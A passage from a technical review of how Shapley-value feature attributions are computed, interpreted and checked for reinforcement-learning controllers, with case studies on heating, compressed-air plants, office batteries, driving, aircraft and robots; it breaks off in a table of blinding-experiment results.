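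Both sets of scores add up to 1.4 kW because both reference states draw 1.0 kW. The first set explains why this home uses more power than an empty one at its setpoint. The second explains why it uses more than it would on an evening when the same people were home and warm. A householder who asks "why is the heating on so high tonight?" probably wants the second explanation. If half the reference data come from empty homes and half from occupied ones, the scores are the averages of the two sets: +1.75, +0.25 and −0.6.

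The reference is usually a collection of recorded states. Beechey and colleagues use all the states the controller visits, weighted by how often it visits them. If a heating controller runs from October to April, a sunny March afternoon is mild compared with this reference, so the month and the outdoor temperature may get large scores for the low heating. If the reference were other sunny March afternoons, the month and temperature would get scores close to zero. Beechey and colleagues criticise the traffic-signal study by Rizzo and colleagues for not specifying which states its scores refer to, because readers are then likely to misinterpret the scores.

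Beechey and colleagues prove that, with this reference, each feature's behaviour and prediction scores both average exactly zero over all the states the controller visits. This is because the scores measure departures from the average, which cancel out. A chart of global importance therefore has to average the sizes of the scores and ignore their signs, so it cannot show whether a reading tends to raise or lower the heating.

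### When readings move together

Once the reference data are chosen, there are still several ways to fill in an unknown reading. Let s be the present state, S a state drawn from the reference data, C the set of known readings and f the output to explain. Independent sampling, often called marginal, keeps the known readings and takes all the others from a random reference state:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(s_C, S_{\bar C})\bigr]$$

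Conditional sampling uses only reference states that agree with the known readings:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(S) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr]$$

If the readings are unrelated, the two give the same scores. If they are correlated, independent sampling can produce combinations that never occur. A third method, causal SHAP, sets the known readings to their values as if someone had forced them there, and lets only the readings that they physically influence adjust:

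$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(S) \mid do(S_C = s_C)\bigr]$$

A variant of the heating example brings out the differences. Suppose the room is always 2 degrees too cold and the price is always high, and people are home half the time. The controller then asks for 2.4 kW when the home is occupied and 1.4 kW when it is empty, an average of 1.9 kW. Now add a sensor that detects whether the lights are on, which they are exactly when someone is home. One version of the controller uses the occupancy sensor and ignores the lights. A second version uses the lights and ignores the occupancy sensor. With someone at home, these are the scores, in kilowatts:

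| Controller uses | Sampling | Occupancy | Lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | Independent | +0.5 | 0 |
| Occupancy | Conditional | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Occupancy | Causal | +0.5 | 0 |
| Lights | Independent | 0 | +0.5 |
| Lights | Conditional | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Lights | Causal | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Conditional sampling cannot distinguish the two controllers, because it uses only states that occur, and in those states both give the same output. Independent sampling does distinguish them, but only by including states that never occur, such as an empty home with the lights on. Causal SHAP gives occupancy some credit even when the controller ignores that sensor, because people coming home turn the lights on. It gives the lights no credit when the controller ignores them, because turning on the lights does not affect whether anyone is home.

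The road-sign scores depend on the same choice. Distance gets +0.25 for the right turn because Beechey and colleagues use conditional sampling. They also work through a car that follows the arrow when the arrow is visible and otherwise picks a side at random. For this car, direction gets +0.5 and distance gets 0. Independent sampling gives the same scores for a car that uses only the arrow.

The case for independent sampling is that it always gives a score of zero to a reading the policy does not use. Conditional sampling can give such a reading credit because it is correlated with one the policy does use. This matters to someone deciding which sensor to repair first, because if the controller ignores the lights, a broken light sensor will do no harm, whatever score conditional sampling gives it.

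The policy's output in an impossible state may be meaningless, so Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional sampling. They also give a mathematical reason. Of all the policies that use only the known readings, the conditional average is the closest to the original policy, measured by the mean squared difference in action probabilities. *ReShap* and *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) both adopt the conditional formula, *ReShap* on the grounds that simple masking is liable to give unreliable scores.

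Beechey and colleagues respond to the objection about unused readings by pointing out that neural networks tend to use every input to some degree, so a truly unused one is rare. This only partly answers the objection, because conditional sampling could still give a large score to a wind reading that the policy uses slightly but could do without, if wind is correlated with outdoor temperature. Independent sampling is better for an engineer who wants to know what would happen if a sensor failed, but the engineer should check that the artificial states are at least plausible. Conditional sampling suits someone who wants to know which readings carry the information behind a decision, whether or not the network uses them.

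Conditional scores are also harder to compute. The 2023 paper notes that the SHAP software package offered only independent sampling, so the studies that used it had assumed independence, intentionally or not. Sampling conditionally from records requires past states that match the known readings, but two temperature readings with several decimal places almost never match. If each reading matched only the present state, any one reading would reveal as much as all of them together, and all 34 readings of the Madrid heating policy would get the same score. In practice, conditional sampling therefore needs a model of which readings go together, and errors in that model carry over into the scores.

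### Causal SHAP on a robot arm

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compares KernelSHAP, which samples independently, with causal SHAP on a real robot arm. The arm must move a lever from a random starting angle to within 0.025 radians of a random target angle. Its controller takes eight inputs: three joint angles, the gripper opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. It outputs a movement for each of the three joints and a command to open or close the gripper.

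To use causal SHAP, someone has to specify which readings influence which. Remman and colleagues put the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper opening and the two distances, and then the lever's current angle. The joint angles come before the distances because moving a joint moves the gripper. They ran 15 test episodes on the real arm and explained three moments from them, when the arm pushed, grasped and pulled the lever.

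KernelSHAP generally gave more credit to the two distances, and causal SHAP gave more to the joint angles. The difference was clearest when the arm pulled the lever. During that movement, the two distances made up over half of the total size of the KernelSHAP scores for three of the four outputs. The distances and joint angles contain much of the same information about where the arm is, so the methods differ in how they divide credit for it. Remman and colleagues favour the causal scores because the controller moves the joints directly and needs their positions to do so.

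They conclude that causal scores can agree better with human intuition. The evidence is thin because it consists of the researchers' own reading of three moments. It is also partly circular. They say the joint angles score higher under causal SHAP because they come earlier in the ordering, but the researchers chose that ordering to match their understanding of the arm. One result was counterintuitive: at the moment of grasping, the lever's current angle had the lowest causal scores overall, even though the arm needs to know where the lever is to grasp it. They suspect that causal SHAP assigned some of the credit for the lever's angle to readings earlier in the ordering.

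The ordering was a compromise. The target angle influences none of the other readings, but the software required a place for it in the sequence. The software also treated the joint angles as influencing the gripper opening, which Remman and colleagues say is not necessarily true. They put the target first and expected the calculation to show that it had no indirect effects. The results were consistent with this, since the target scored about the same under both methods.

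The ordering would be harder to write down for a house. The sun warms the rooms, so sunlight belongs before room temperature. But room temperature also depends on the water temperature the controller chose hours ago, partly in response to earlier room temperatures. An ordering of the readings at one moment cannot represent such loops. A heating engineer could still supply a rough ordering without knowing any machine learning, and this is one of the few steps in the procedure where a domain expert knows more than the machine-learning specialist.

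### How much reference data is enough

Every reference state adds to KernelSHAP's computing time. With 2,000 sampled subsets, one explanation takes 10,000 policy runs with five reference states and two million with 1,000. Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), tested how much the larger number improves accuracy.

They trained controllers for six simulated tasks. One lands a spacecraft on the moon, and the other five make robots of various shapes swim, hop, walk or run. The controllers have between 8 and 27 readings and between two and eight continuous outputs. For each task the experiment went as follows:

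1. Record the states from ten episodes, which gave about 1,700 states for the lander and 10,000 for each robot.
2. Reduce these to a reference set of 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 1,000 states, either by drawing them at random or by grouping similar states into clusters and using the centre of each cluster.
3. Compute KernelSHAP scores for the same 1,000 test states with each reference set, and repeat this five times.
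4. Measure how far the scores from each smaller set are from those computed with 1,000 reference states.

With random draws, the error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of states, as the error of an average normally does, so halving it took about four times as many states. Clustering gave smaller errors, and in five of the six tasks the error also fell faster as the set grew. For the lander, the fitted curves give an error of about 0.23 standard deviations of the controller's output with five random states and 0.14 with five cluster centres. With 100 states, the errors are about 0.05 for random draws and 0.01 for clustering. Clustering took tens of seconds at most, whereas computing the scores for the more complex robots took hours.

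Engelhardt and colleagues conclude that five reference states are enough, but their threshold is generous. They require the error, averaged over all readings and outputs, to be clearly smaller than the standard deviation of the scores. An error that meets this threshold could still change the order of the less important readings. Five states are probably enough to find the one or two readings that dominate, but an engineer who wants to compare the eighth reading with the ninth should use more.

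The result may also transfer poorly to a building. A running robot repeats the same few movements, so a handful of states can represent most of what it does. A heating plant has cold nights, holidays and heatwaves, and five states could easily leave out the rare conditions. When a reading is either on or off, a cluster centre can also have an impossible value, such as an occupancy of 0.5.

Both the scores in this experiment and the benchmark use independent sampling, so the experiment measures only how quickly KernelSHAP converges. If the scores it converges to depend on impossible states, more reference data will make them more precise without removing that dependence. The experiment also covers only behaviour. Engelhardt and colleagues considered explaining the return instead, but left it for later work because it needs more computation.

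### Training networks to predict the scores

Sampling from scratch for each state is too slow when someone wants conditional scores, or outcome scores, for thousands of states. Beechey and Şimşek built FastSVERL for this purpose, and it trains a network to predict Shapley values. For behaviour, it trains two networks, one after the other.

The first network learns what the controller does when some readings are hidden. During training it receives states that the controller has visited, with a random selection of readings replaced by a value that never occurs. It has to predict the probability π(s, a) that the controller takes action a in the complete state s:

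$$\text{minimise}\quad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\pi(s,a) - \hat v_{s,a}(C)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The network cannot always predict correctly, because many complete states look identical once some readings are hidden. Its best prediction is the average over those states, which is the conditional value v(C). The network therefore learns these values without a separate model of which readings go together.

The second network predicts the scores themselves. For a random subset C, drawn with the KernelSHAP weights, the predicted scores of the readings in C should add up to the change in output that comes from knowing them:

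$$\text{minimise}\quad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\hat v_{s,a}(C) - \hat v_{s,a}(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in C}\hat\phi_i(s,a)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Computing outcome scores requires an additional network that estimates the return when the controller lacks certain readings in a certain state. Without it, one would have to estimate the return separately for every state and every subset of readings.

Beechey and Şimşek checked the accuracy on games small enough for exact calculation. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error of each network fell below 0.01. Errors accumulated from one network to the next, so scores based on a learned first network were less accurate than scores based on exact values. A squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which would be large compared with scores like the road sign's 0.25, so the bound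 alone does not guarantee that small scores are in the right order.

For larger games, Beechey and Şimşek could measure only whether training converged. The largest game has 36 features and at least 280 billion states, so an exact explanation of one decision would take about 2 × 10²² steps. The first network needed about 1.2 million training updates to converge and the second about 0.7 million, much the same as in games with 24 and 30 features. Beechey and Şimşek point out that convergence does not establish accuracy. The second network may have learned to explain the first network's mistakes.

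How the amount of computation grows with the size of the problem is less clear than it appears from these figures. In a separate test on grids of different sizes, the number of updates needed to reach a fixed error grew with the number of states, while extra features made little difference. But in the large Mastermind games, the number of updates hardly changed even though the number of states grew more than six-thousandfold, possibly because a good player visits only a small fraction of the states. Beechey and Şimşek did not record computing time, so their results don't show how long FastSVERL would take on a given machine.

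The scores can also be trained without the first network. Each training step picks one recorded state that matches the visible readings and uses the controller's action probability there as the target. This is a noisy estimate of the average, but the noise evens out over many steps. In the small Mastermind game, this halved the total training and gave scores as accurate as those trained on exact values. It saves little training for outcome scores, because most of that training goes into the network that estimates returns.

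Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks alongside a controller that was still learning, and varied how often they updated the networks to see how well they kept up. With one or two updates per controller update, the error jumped whenever the controller improved quickly, but with ten or more it stayed fairly low. When nobody can run the finished controller to collect new data, they train the networks on records from its earlier learning and give more weight to actions the finished controller would also take. In the small Mastermind game, this weighting reduced the error, but not to the level reached with fresh data. In an occupied house, each new record takes half an hour of heating the home, so old records or a simulator may be the only practical source of data.

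All of these tests used games or grids with few possible actions and readings that take a few distinct values. Beechey and Şimşek expect the method to extend to continuous actions, but they describe continuous readings as a key challenge because recorded data cover so few of the possible states. A heating plant has this problem because its readings include dozens of temperatures and humidities.

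## Reading the scores: what they have shown about particular controllers

Researchers usually plot feature scores in one of four ways. A bar chart shows the average size of each reading's scores over many states. A scatter plot shows one reading's scores against its values. A waterfall chart shows how the scores for a single decision add up, and a time plot shows how the scores vary as conditions change. Any of these can mislead a reader who doesn't know which states, output and reference data it is based on.

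### A compressed-air plant

In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues use all four charts on controllers for a tool factory's compressed-air supply. The plant has three 30 kW compressors, two with variable speed and one with a fixed speed that is either on or off. The controller reads the air pressure, a demand forecast and each compressor's current load, then sets a level for each compressor. The forecast covers one, three or five steps of five seconds, depending on the version. The reward penalises electricity use, pressure above a reference value, and switching the fixed-speed compressor too often.

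Bezold and colleagues trained the controller in simulation and tested it on demand data from the factory. On the one day they chart, it used about 4% less energy than the installed controller because it kept the pressure lower. They conclude that the controller behaves in a physically plausible way, anticipates demand and respects the plant's limits.

Their first test needs no feature scores. They fixed the pressure at one of five values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar, raised the forecast demand from zero to three times what the largest compressor can deliver, and recorded the policy's output. At the lower pressures, output rose with demand. The curve was smooth with one compressor, but with three it had steps, which they interpret as the policy bringing in another machine. This is the best evidence for physical plausibility, because it shows the policy's actual output and needs no reference data.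 An engineer can use such a curve much like a heating curve. But each curve shows the effect of changing only one reading, so the test covers a small part of the conditions the controller may encounter.

### Bar charts of average scores

For the bar charts, Bezold and colleagues computed SHAP scores for 120 states, using 1,024 reference states, and averaged the absolute values of each reading's scores. Pressure has the longest bar in every version of the finished controller, and the forecast for the next five seconds usually comes second. Average gradients give the same ranking except in the version with three compressors and a three-step forecast, where SHAP ranks one compressor's load above the forecast and gradients reverse that order.

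In a version with a single compressor, pressure has a score of 0.374, as a fraction of the compressor's maximum setting. Bezold and colleagues describe this as an increase in output, but the bars show only the size of an effect, so pressure may raise or lower the output.

The bars for the compressor loads are mostly short, and Bezold and colleagues conclude that these readings play a secondary role. However, each score measures a reading's effect on the sum of the three compressors' settings. If one compressor is running hard and the controller moves some of its work to another, the total stays the same, so the load reading scores zero even though it changed both settings. The charts therefore show what determines how much air the plant makes, but not what determines which compressor makes it. Separate charts for each compressor would show that.

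The choice of states also affects the bars. Bezold and colleagues generated their states at random, so they may cover a wider range of pressures than the plant meets in normal operation. If so, the charts make pressure look more important than it normally is.

Bezold and colleagues also drew the chart for a controller that had completed only five rounds of training. One compressor's load ranked first, ahead of pressure and the forecast. They call this ranking incorrect and argue that scores are informative only once a controller performs reasonably well. But the scores may have been accurate, since the barely trained controller may have relied on the wrong reading. Detecting this is one of the main reasons to compute scores, though nobody needed them here because everyone knew how little training the controller had. Still, the comparison suggests that a bar chart can help tell a bad controller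 from a good one. It also gives a reason to look harder at the finished version of the same controller, in which that compressor's load still ranks above the forecast.

### Scatter plots of score against value

A scatter plot has one dot for each state, with the reading's value on the horizontal axis and its score on the vertical. It shows the direction of the reading's effect, which a bar chart leaves out. In the version with three compressors and a one-step forecast, the dots for pressure lie close to a straight line that slopes down. Low pressure raises the output and high pressure lowers it. The dots for the forecast lie close to a line that slopes up.

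Bezold and colleagues take the second line as a sign that the controller anticipates demand. It does raise output before the demand arrives, but the controller is given the forecast and doesn't compute it, and the forecast in this version reaches only five seconds ahead. In the versions with longer forecasts, the gradients for the later values were smaller than for the first, so the controller anticipates demand by a few seconds.

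The compressor loads give noisier clouds of dots. Surprisingly, the fixed-speed compressor tends to have a negative score when it is off, which means the controller then asks for less air in total. Bezold and colleagues suggest that when demand is low, even this compressor's minimum output would be too much, but they say this may need further investigation. Another possible explanation is that the reward penalises frequent switching, so the controller may get more reward by leaving the compressor off once it has stopped. Training the controller with a different switching penalty would show whether the pattern changes.

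### Waterfall charts for one decision

A waterfall chart starts from the *base value*, which is the average output over the reference states. It then adds the readings' scores one after another until it reaches the output for the state in question. Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, published an example with numbers in 2021. Their controller drives a simulated car along a single-lane road with changing speed limits. Its action ranges from −1 for the hardest braking to +1 for the strongest acceleration. At 270 m, shortly after the speed limit had gone up, the chart adds up as follows:

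| Reading | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | | 0.08 |
| Current speed, 21.7 m/s | −0.78 | −0.70 |
| Previous acceleration, 2.1 m/s² | +0.09 | −0.61 |
| Current speed limit, 33.3 m/s | +1.45 | 0.84 |
| Next two speed limits and the distances to them | +0.16 | 1.00 |

The car accelerates as hard as it can, and according to the scores, the high speed limit accounts for most of this. The −0.78 for the car's speed means that the controller accelerates less at 21.7 m/s than it would, on average, at the speeds in the reference data. It doesn't mean that the car was going too fast, since it was well below the limit.

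Bezold and colleagues drew nine waterfall charts for the compressed-air controller, one for each combination of low, normal and high pressure with zero, half and full forecast demand. The pressure reading strongly lowers the controller's output at the highest pressure and strongly raises it at the lowest. They take this as evidence that the controller has learned the plant's safety limits, but the charts support only the weaker claim that it acts in the right direction near those limits. Whether it acts strongly enough to keep the pressure below 8 bar depends on the plant. The evidence that it does is the pressure curve for the charted day, which stays under the limit throughout.

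The strong response to low pressure is harder to explain. Taken literally, the published reward formula penalises pressure only above the reference value, so the best policy would be to leave every compressor off. Something else in the training must have discouraged low pressure. Readers can notice a puzzle like this from a waterfall plot, but they need the training code to resolve it.

### Scores along a route or over time

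Liessner and colleagues plot each reading along a whole journey and colour the line by its score. Red means the reading raises the acceleration, blue means it lowers it, and grey means it has little effect. The line for speed is red over the first 70 m because the car is still slow. The line for the distance to the next speed limit turns blue at around 300 m as a lower limit approaches. If the car was already accelerating, that reading also raises the new acceleration, which fits the reward's penalty for jerky driving. They found that some knowledge of driving was enough to explain these patterns, so the scores mostly confirmed what they expected.

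A grey line can mean that a reading doesn't matter to the controller or that the reading never changed. The lines for the speed limit after next are mostly grey, and Liessner and colleagues conclude that this information seems less important to the controller. But on this route, the limit never changed twice within the car's 150 m range of view, so the reading for the second distance stayed at 150 m. Because the reference data came from the same drive, that reading always equalled its reference value and had to score about zero, whatever the controller would have done with a different value.

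One of the compressed-air study's artificial sweeps varies demand at constant pressure, and the forecast's scores rise and fall with demand. The other varies the pressure, and the pressure's scores stay positive throughout, although the scatter plot shows negative scores at high pressure. Both results can be right if the sweep covered only the lower pressures. Because the sweeps hold all other readings fixed, they leave out the feedback in a real plant, where extra output would raise the pressure and the controller would then have to respond.

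The network also has a memory component, which carries information from one step to the next, but Bezold and colleagues describe the policy as depending only on the present state. If the finished policy does use its memory, scores for the present readings leave out whatever the memory contributes.

### A battery in an office building

Butt and colleagues, who retrained their office-battery controllers without individual readings, also used a decision tree to explain the best one. They sorted its actions into charging, discharging and idling, and trained the tree, with up to five levels, to imitate those choices.

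The tree first checks the battery's state of charge. If it is above 90%, the battery discharges. Otherwise the tree checks other readings, the most important of which are the battery's power, the current price, the forecast price half an hour ahead and the humidity. An energy engineer would expect most of these to matter. The 90% rule also fits the training set-up, which penalised any attempt to overcharge the battery.

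Why humidity matters is less obvious, but this controller had also lost most of its profit when retrained without it. Humidity may stand in for the time of day. The controller's readings include the day, month and year but not the hour, and outdoor humidity usually falls in the afternoon and rises at night. If so, adding a clock might make the humidity sensor unnecessary.

The tree is a poor substitute for the policy. On the test data, the policy gained €568 over the existing controller and the tree gained €29. One likely cause is that the tree only chooses between charging, discharging and idling, while the policy can set any current up to 60 amps in either direction. The tree may also leave out the readings that the policy used to gain the other €539. Butt and colleagues acknowledge that their trees are approximations, but suggest that this one could replace the existing controller where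 a simple, transparent system is wanted, since it did slightly better than that controller.

The tree also depends on the data used to build it. Butt and colleagues ran the same policy on a year of simulated data and fitted a new tree to its actions. The new tree relied mainly on the state of charge and solar generation, and used price and humidity much less than the earlier tree did.

For forecasts, the best evidence comes from the retraining experiments. These are the profits in euros for the four learning algorithms in the comparison:

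| Algorithm | All readings | Without demand forecast | Without price forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 568 | 430 | 332 |
| PPO | 223 | −9,237 | 212 |
| SAC | −132 | −7 | −1,573 |
| DQN | −21 | −5 | −7 |

Butt and colleagues conclude that forecasts clearly matter to A2C and PPO. The A2C figures support this for both forecasts, but PPO barely changed without the price forecast, and its loss of more than €9,000 without the demand forecast looks more like the result of a failed training run than a measure of the forecast's value. DQN did slightly better without either forecast.

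A2C also earned slightly more, €591, without the current demand. Butt and colleagues explain that demand has to be met in any case, so only the forecast helps the controller prepare. Their explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and the €23 difference could easily be chance.

### Traffic signals and power grids

Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control*, trained a controller on real traffic data for a roundabout with traffic lights. The controller chooses among 11 phases, which are combinations of red and green. They used SHAP to estimate how the detectors in the road affected its choice, and they report meaningful explanations in terms of traffic volume and lane occupancy. A traffic engineer would expect these to matter, since a queue should make the controller favour a phase that clears it.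 According to Liessner and colleagues, Rizzo and colleagues also mention overfitting and unintuitive explanations as remaining problems. The unintuitive explanations may deserve more attention than the expected ones, because an engineer could learn something new from them.

Some newer traffic-signal controllers have the explanation built in. Kwesiga, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, use attention layers whose weights link signal phases to the traffic volumes and queues on particular approaches to an intersection. They report that the weights agree with established principles of traffic engineering. This agreement is reassuring, but the weights again show engineers what they already knew.

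*Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied SHAP to power grids, where a controller may have to act within seconds of a fault. Saulières lists the study among those that use Deep SHAP. Beechey and colleagues reviewed two grid-emergency studies, and both explained a predicted return rather than the controller's actions.

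### An aircraft close to stalling

The clearest case of scores revealing something unexpected is in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning* (de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen, 2023), a Delft University of Technology study of a controller that keeps learning while it flies a simulated Cessna Citation. Earlier work had found that in normal flight the controller learns linear control laws, in which each control surface moves in proportion to the readings. The researchers flew the aircraft just above its stalling speed and, in a separate test, at a sideslip angle of 13 degrees. The scatter plots were still nearly straight lines. This surprised the researchers, because the aircraft's response is non-linear in these conditions and a non-linear control law seemed likely.

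They then checked the result:

1. They measured the slope of the line for each reading.
2. They built a linear controller from these slopes.
3. They applied it to the recorded flight and compared its commands with the real ones.

The commands matched closely for the rolling manoeuvre but not for the two pitching manoeuvres. SHAP treats a network as fixed, so the researchers had used the weights from the middle of each stretch of flight. The weights had varied by less than 10% of the largest one, but this was enough to change the controller's behaviour. The match was much better when the researchers divided one stretch into ten parts and a single cycle of the other into six, and computed new scores for each part.

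They conclude that the controller uses a simple linear law and keeps adjusting its slopes, with slight curves only during sudden recoveries from a stall. Their evidence is stronger than a plausible-looking chart because they compared what the scores implied with what the controller did. However, any smooth curve looks straighter over a shorter stretch, so dividing the flight makes a linear law fit better even if the controller isn't quite linear.

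Like the second distance in the car study, the target for the sideslip angle had to score zero, because it was 13 degrees throughout. Its zero scores for the ailerons and the rudder therefore don't support another of de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen's conclusions, that the controller maintains the angle without relying on the target.

### A robot with a laser scanner

A bar chart becomes unreadable when a controller has hundreds of similar readings. In *Using Shapley Additive Explanations to Explain a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024), Remman and Lekkas used a map instead for a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that measures distances in 180 directions. They drew the laser points around the robot and coloured each one by its score. Deep SHAP produced about 14 sets of scores a second, while KernelSHAP produced about one every two seconds, so with Deep SHAP the colours could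 nearly keep up with the robot as it moved.

When the robot had to pass between two columns, the points on each column favoured a turn away from it, as expected of a robot that avoids obstacles. Surprisingly, many points on the walls around the room had large scores with no obvious pattern, even though the walls were farther away. The scores could also change sharply from one time step to the next, and these changes are easy to misread.

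To make the picture clearer, Remman and Lekkas grouped neighbouring points and showed the average score of each group. The columns kept their colours, and most of the noise on the walls disappeared. Averaging would hide the one pattern that had surprised them, and they acknowledge that it could hide some of the complexity in how the controller decides.

### Faults that the scores pointed to

Remman and Lekkas suspect that the robot had memorised its training room and was using the walls to work out where it was. They argue that if it were only avoiding obstacles, the nearest ones should consistently have the largest scores. The suspicion is reasonable, since the robot trained in a single room. But they didn't try the robot in a second room, so the suspicion remains unconfirmed, and they leave methods for reducing overfitting to future work.

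The Delft study has a similar case. For the rolling manoeuvre, the reward counts errors in roll rate and sideslip but ignores yaw rate, which is how fast the aircraft's nose swings left or right. The scores suggested that the controller's use of the rudder tended to increase the yaw rate, and in the recorded flight the yaw rate did slowly grow. de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen warn that this could eventually cause problems. These scores amount to a few thousandths of a degree of rudder, so the flight record is better evidence than SHAP here. The study doesn't add yaw rate to the reward and retrain the controller.

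*Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the closest thing to a confirmed fault, though in a small grid world and not a plant. The controller has to pick up whichever ball its instruction names. In a neural network, the instruction had negative scores, and the network relied heavily on the squares around the target. In a controller made of decision trees, the target itself had the largest scores, followed by the instruction. The researchers were already looking for this problem, because the task was a test for misleading cues, and they didn't repair the neural network.

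The battery study's overview of its method includes a step in which explanations help refine the policy. PPO earned €436 without the current demand and €223 with it, which is something like an improvement. Butt and colleagues present this result as information about the importance of demand, not as a better controller.

None of these studies reports fixing a fault that feature scores exposed. Engineers may well have fixed such faults without publishing the work, but the published evidence for using SHAP to debug controllers consists mostly of suspected faults. A simple experiment with the TurtleBot could make a convincing case. Researchers would train it in several rooms, then show that the scores for the walls shrink and that the robot can navigate a room it has never seen.

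### Who read the charts

In the compressed-air, battery, car, aircraft and robot studies, the authors interpreted their own charts and reported no tests with other readers. Butt and colleagues write that their explanations could help a layperson who uses the battery, but they considered tests with people outside the scope of their work. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen wrote for reinforcement-learning researchers and control engineers, but they expect that standard control-theory tools could make the findings accessible to a much wider audience.

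Unlike an operator, the authors knew the reward, the training history and the reference data, yet two of the teams still drew conclusions from readings that had never changed. They also knew what a sensible controller should do, which made it easy to accept charts that fit their expectations and to find reasons for those that didn't. Process-control engineers have since reacted to SHAP output, but not for any of these controllers. A fairer test could use charts the compressed-air study already has. Someone could show plant engineers the charts for the finished controller and for the one with five rounds of training, without saying which is which, and ask which controller they would allow to run the compressors.

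## Checking whether the scores are true of the controller

Most of the studies in the previous section judged their scores by whether they made sense. This is weak evidence, because wrong scores can make sense too. A proper check is one that the scores could fail. Researchers use four, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Check | Failure it can catch | What a pass leaves open |
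|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run | Scores that depend on the random sample | The scores may be wrong in the same way every time |
| Change the method | Scores that depend on one method's assumptions | The methods may share a bad assumption |
| Hide a reading and measure the return | A low score for a sensor the controller cannot do without | What happens when several sensors fail together |
| Change the world and watch the controller | A wrong idea of why a reading matters | Situations nobody tried |

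The table omits the test of whether the scores add up to the correct total because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, methods that guarantee this total, such as SHAP, pass the test trivially.

### Repeating the run

Engelhardt and colleagues repeated each setting of their reference-data experiment five times, and the error hardly varied, so sampling noise was a minor problem for their simulated robots.

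Scores can also jump from one moment to the next within a single run, which is easy to mistake for instability or for a change in what matters. Engelhardt and colleagues give an example from Swimmer, a simulated robot with two rotors that moves by bending from side to side. The sideways speed of its tip has a large positive score for one rotor until about step 10, then a large negative one until about step 25. The sign changes because the scores have to add up to the difference between the rotor's action and its average, and the action itself jumps at step 10. The score of any reading that accounts for much of the action has to jump with it. The tip's speed contributes strongly throughout, in whichever direction the rotor is turning, so its role hasn't reversed. Engelhardt and colleagues plot the action above the scores, which makes this much easier to see.

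Repeating the training can change the scores far more than repeating the explanation. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining and rank every pair of features. They checked the proof in the proof language Lean. If two features carry the same information, one training run can produce a model that relies mostly on the first, and another run can produce an equally good model that relies mostly on the second, so a faithful ranking has to reverse between them. Rankings were unstable in this way in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

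Caraker and colleagues say SHAP computes the correct Shapley values for each model. Their remedy is to average the scores over 25 or more retrained models and report ties. They studied prediction models, but their core argument should also apply to controllers whenever training can produce different versions, such as one that relies on the outdoor temperature and another that relies on the month. A firm choosing sensors for its next fifty houses would want the average, but the operator of one installed controller needs the scores for that controller, even if a retrained one might rely on a different input.

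### Changing the method

Afifi (2026), in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, compared plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on policies that plan delivery routes for 50 customers, choosing one stop at a time. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.

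For the policies with the simplest architecture, plain gradients gave about 60% of the total score to vehicle capacity and customer demand. Integrated gradients gave the largest share, over 40%, to delivery time windows. DeepLIFT gave the largest share to the current state of the route, such as the remaining capacity. A dispatcher might send a bigger van based on the first result, or ask customers to accept later deliveries based on the second.

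The methods did agree on one comparison. Afifi trained some policies that could not break a constraint and others that could break one for a penalty. With all three methods, the second group relied more on the running state of the route, by roughly 7 to 11 percentage points for the two gradient methods and about 20 for DeepLIFT. So differences between controllers may be more trustworthy than the ranking of inputs for any one controller, though this is a single study.

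Afifi also tested whether the scores depend on what the policy has learned. The test has three steps:

1. Alter the inputs with the highest scores and count how often the policy's choice changes.
2. Replace the network's weights with random ones and repeat the count.
3. Divide the first rate by the second.

A ratio near one means that the scores work equally well on a network that has learned nothing, so they probably reflect the network's architecture. Policies that represent the customers as a graph did better on this test than those with the simplest architecture. The test is a useful negative control, and the studies of heating, compressed air and batteries could have run it in an afternoon.

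### Hiding a reading and measuring the return

The most informative check so far on reinforcement-learning controllers is the blinding experiment by Engelhardt and colleagues. They used the same six simulated tasks as in their reference-data experiment, and the procedure was as follows:

1. Compute KernelSHAP scores for 1,000 states, with 1,000 reference states.
2. Combine each reading's scores into one importance figure.
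3. Replace that reading with its average value, so that the controller no longer sees it change, and run the controller for 100 episodes.
4. Compare the importance figures with the average returns that remain.

These controllers have several outputs with different ranges, so step 2 needs a formula that puts them on a common scale:

$$\text{FI}_j = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{i=1}^{A}\frac{1}{\sigma(a_i)}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\phi_{j,i}^{(n)}\bigr|\right)$$

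The part in large brackets averages the size of reading j's scores for output i over N states. The formula divides this average by σ, the standard deviation of that output, to remove the units, then averages over all A outputs.

If important readings are the ones the controller most needs, hiding them should leave the lowest returns, so the correlation should be strongly negative:

| Task | Readings | Correlation | Variation in return explained |
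|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.91 | 83% |
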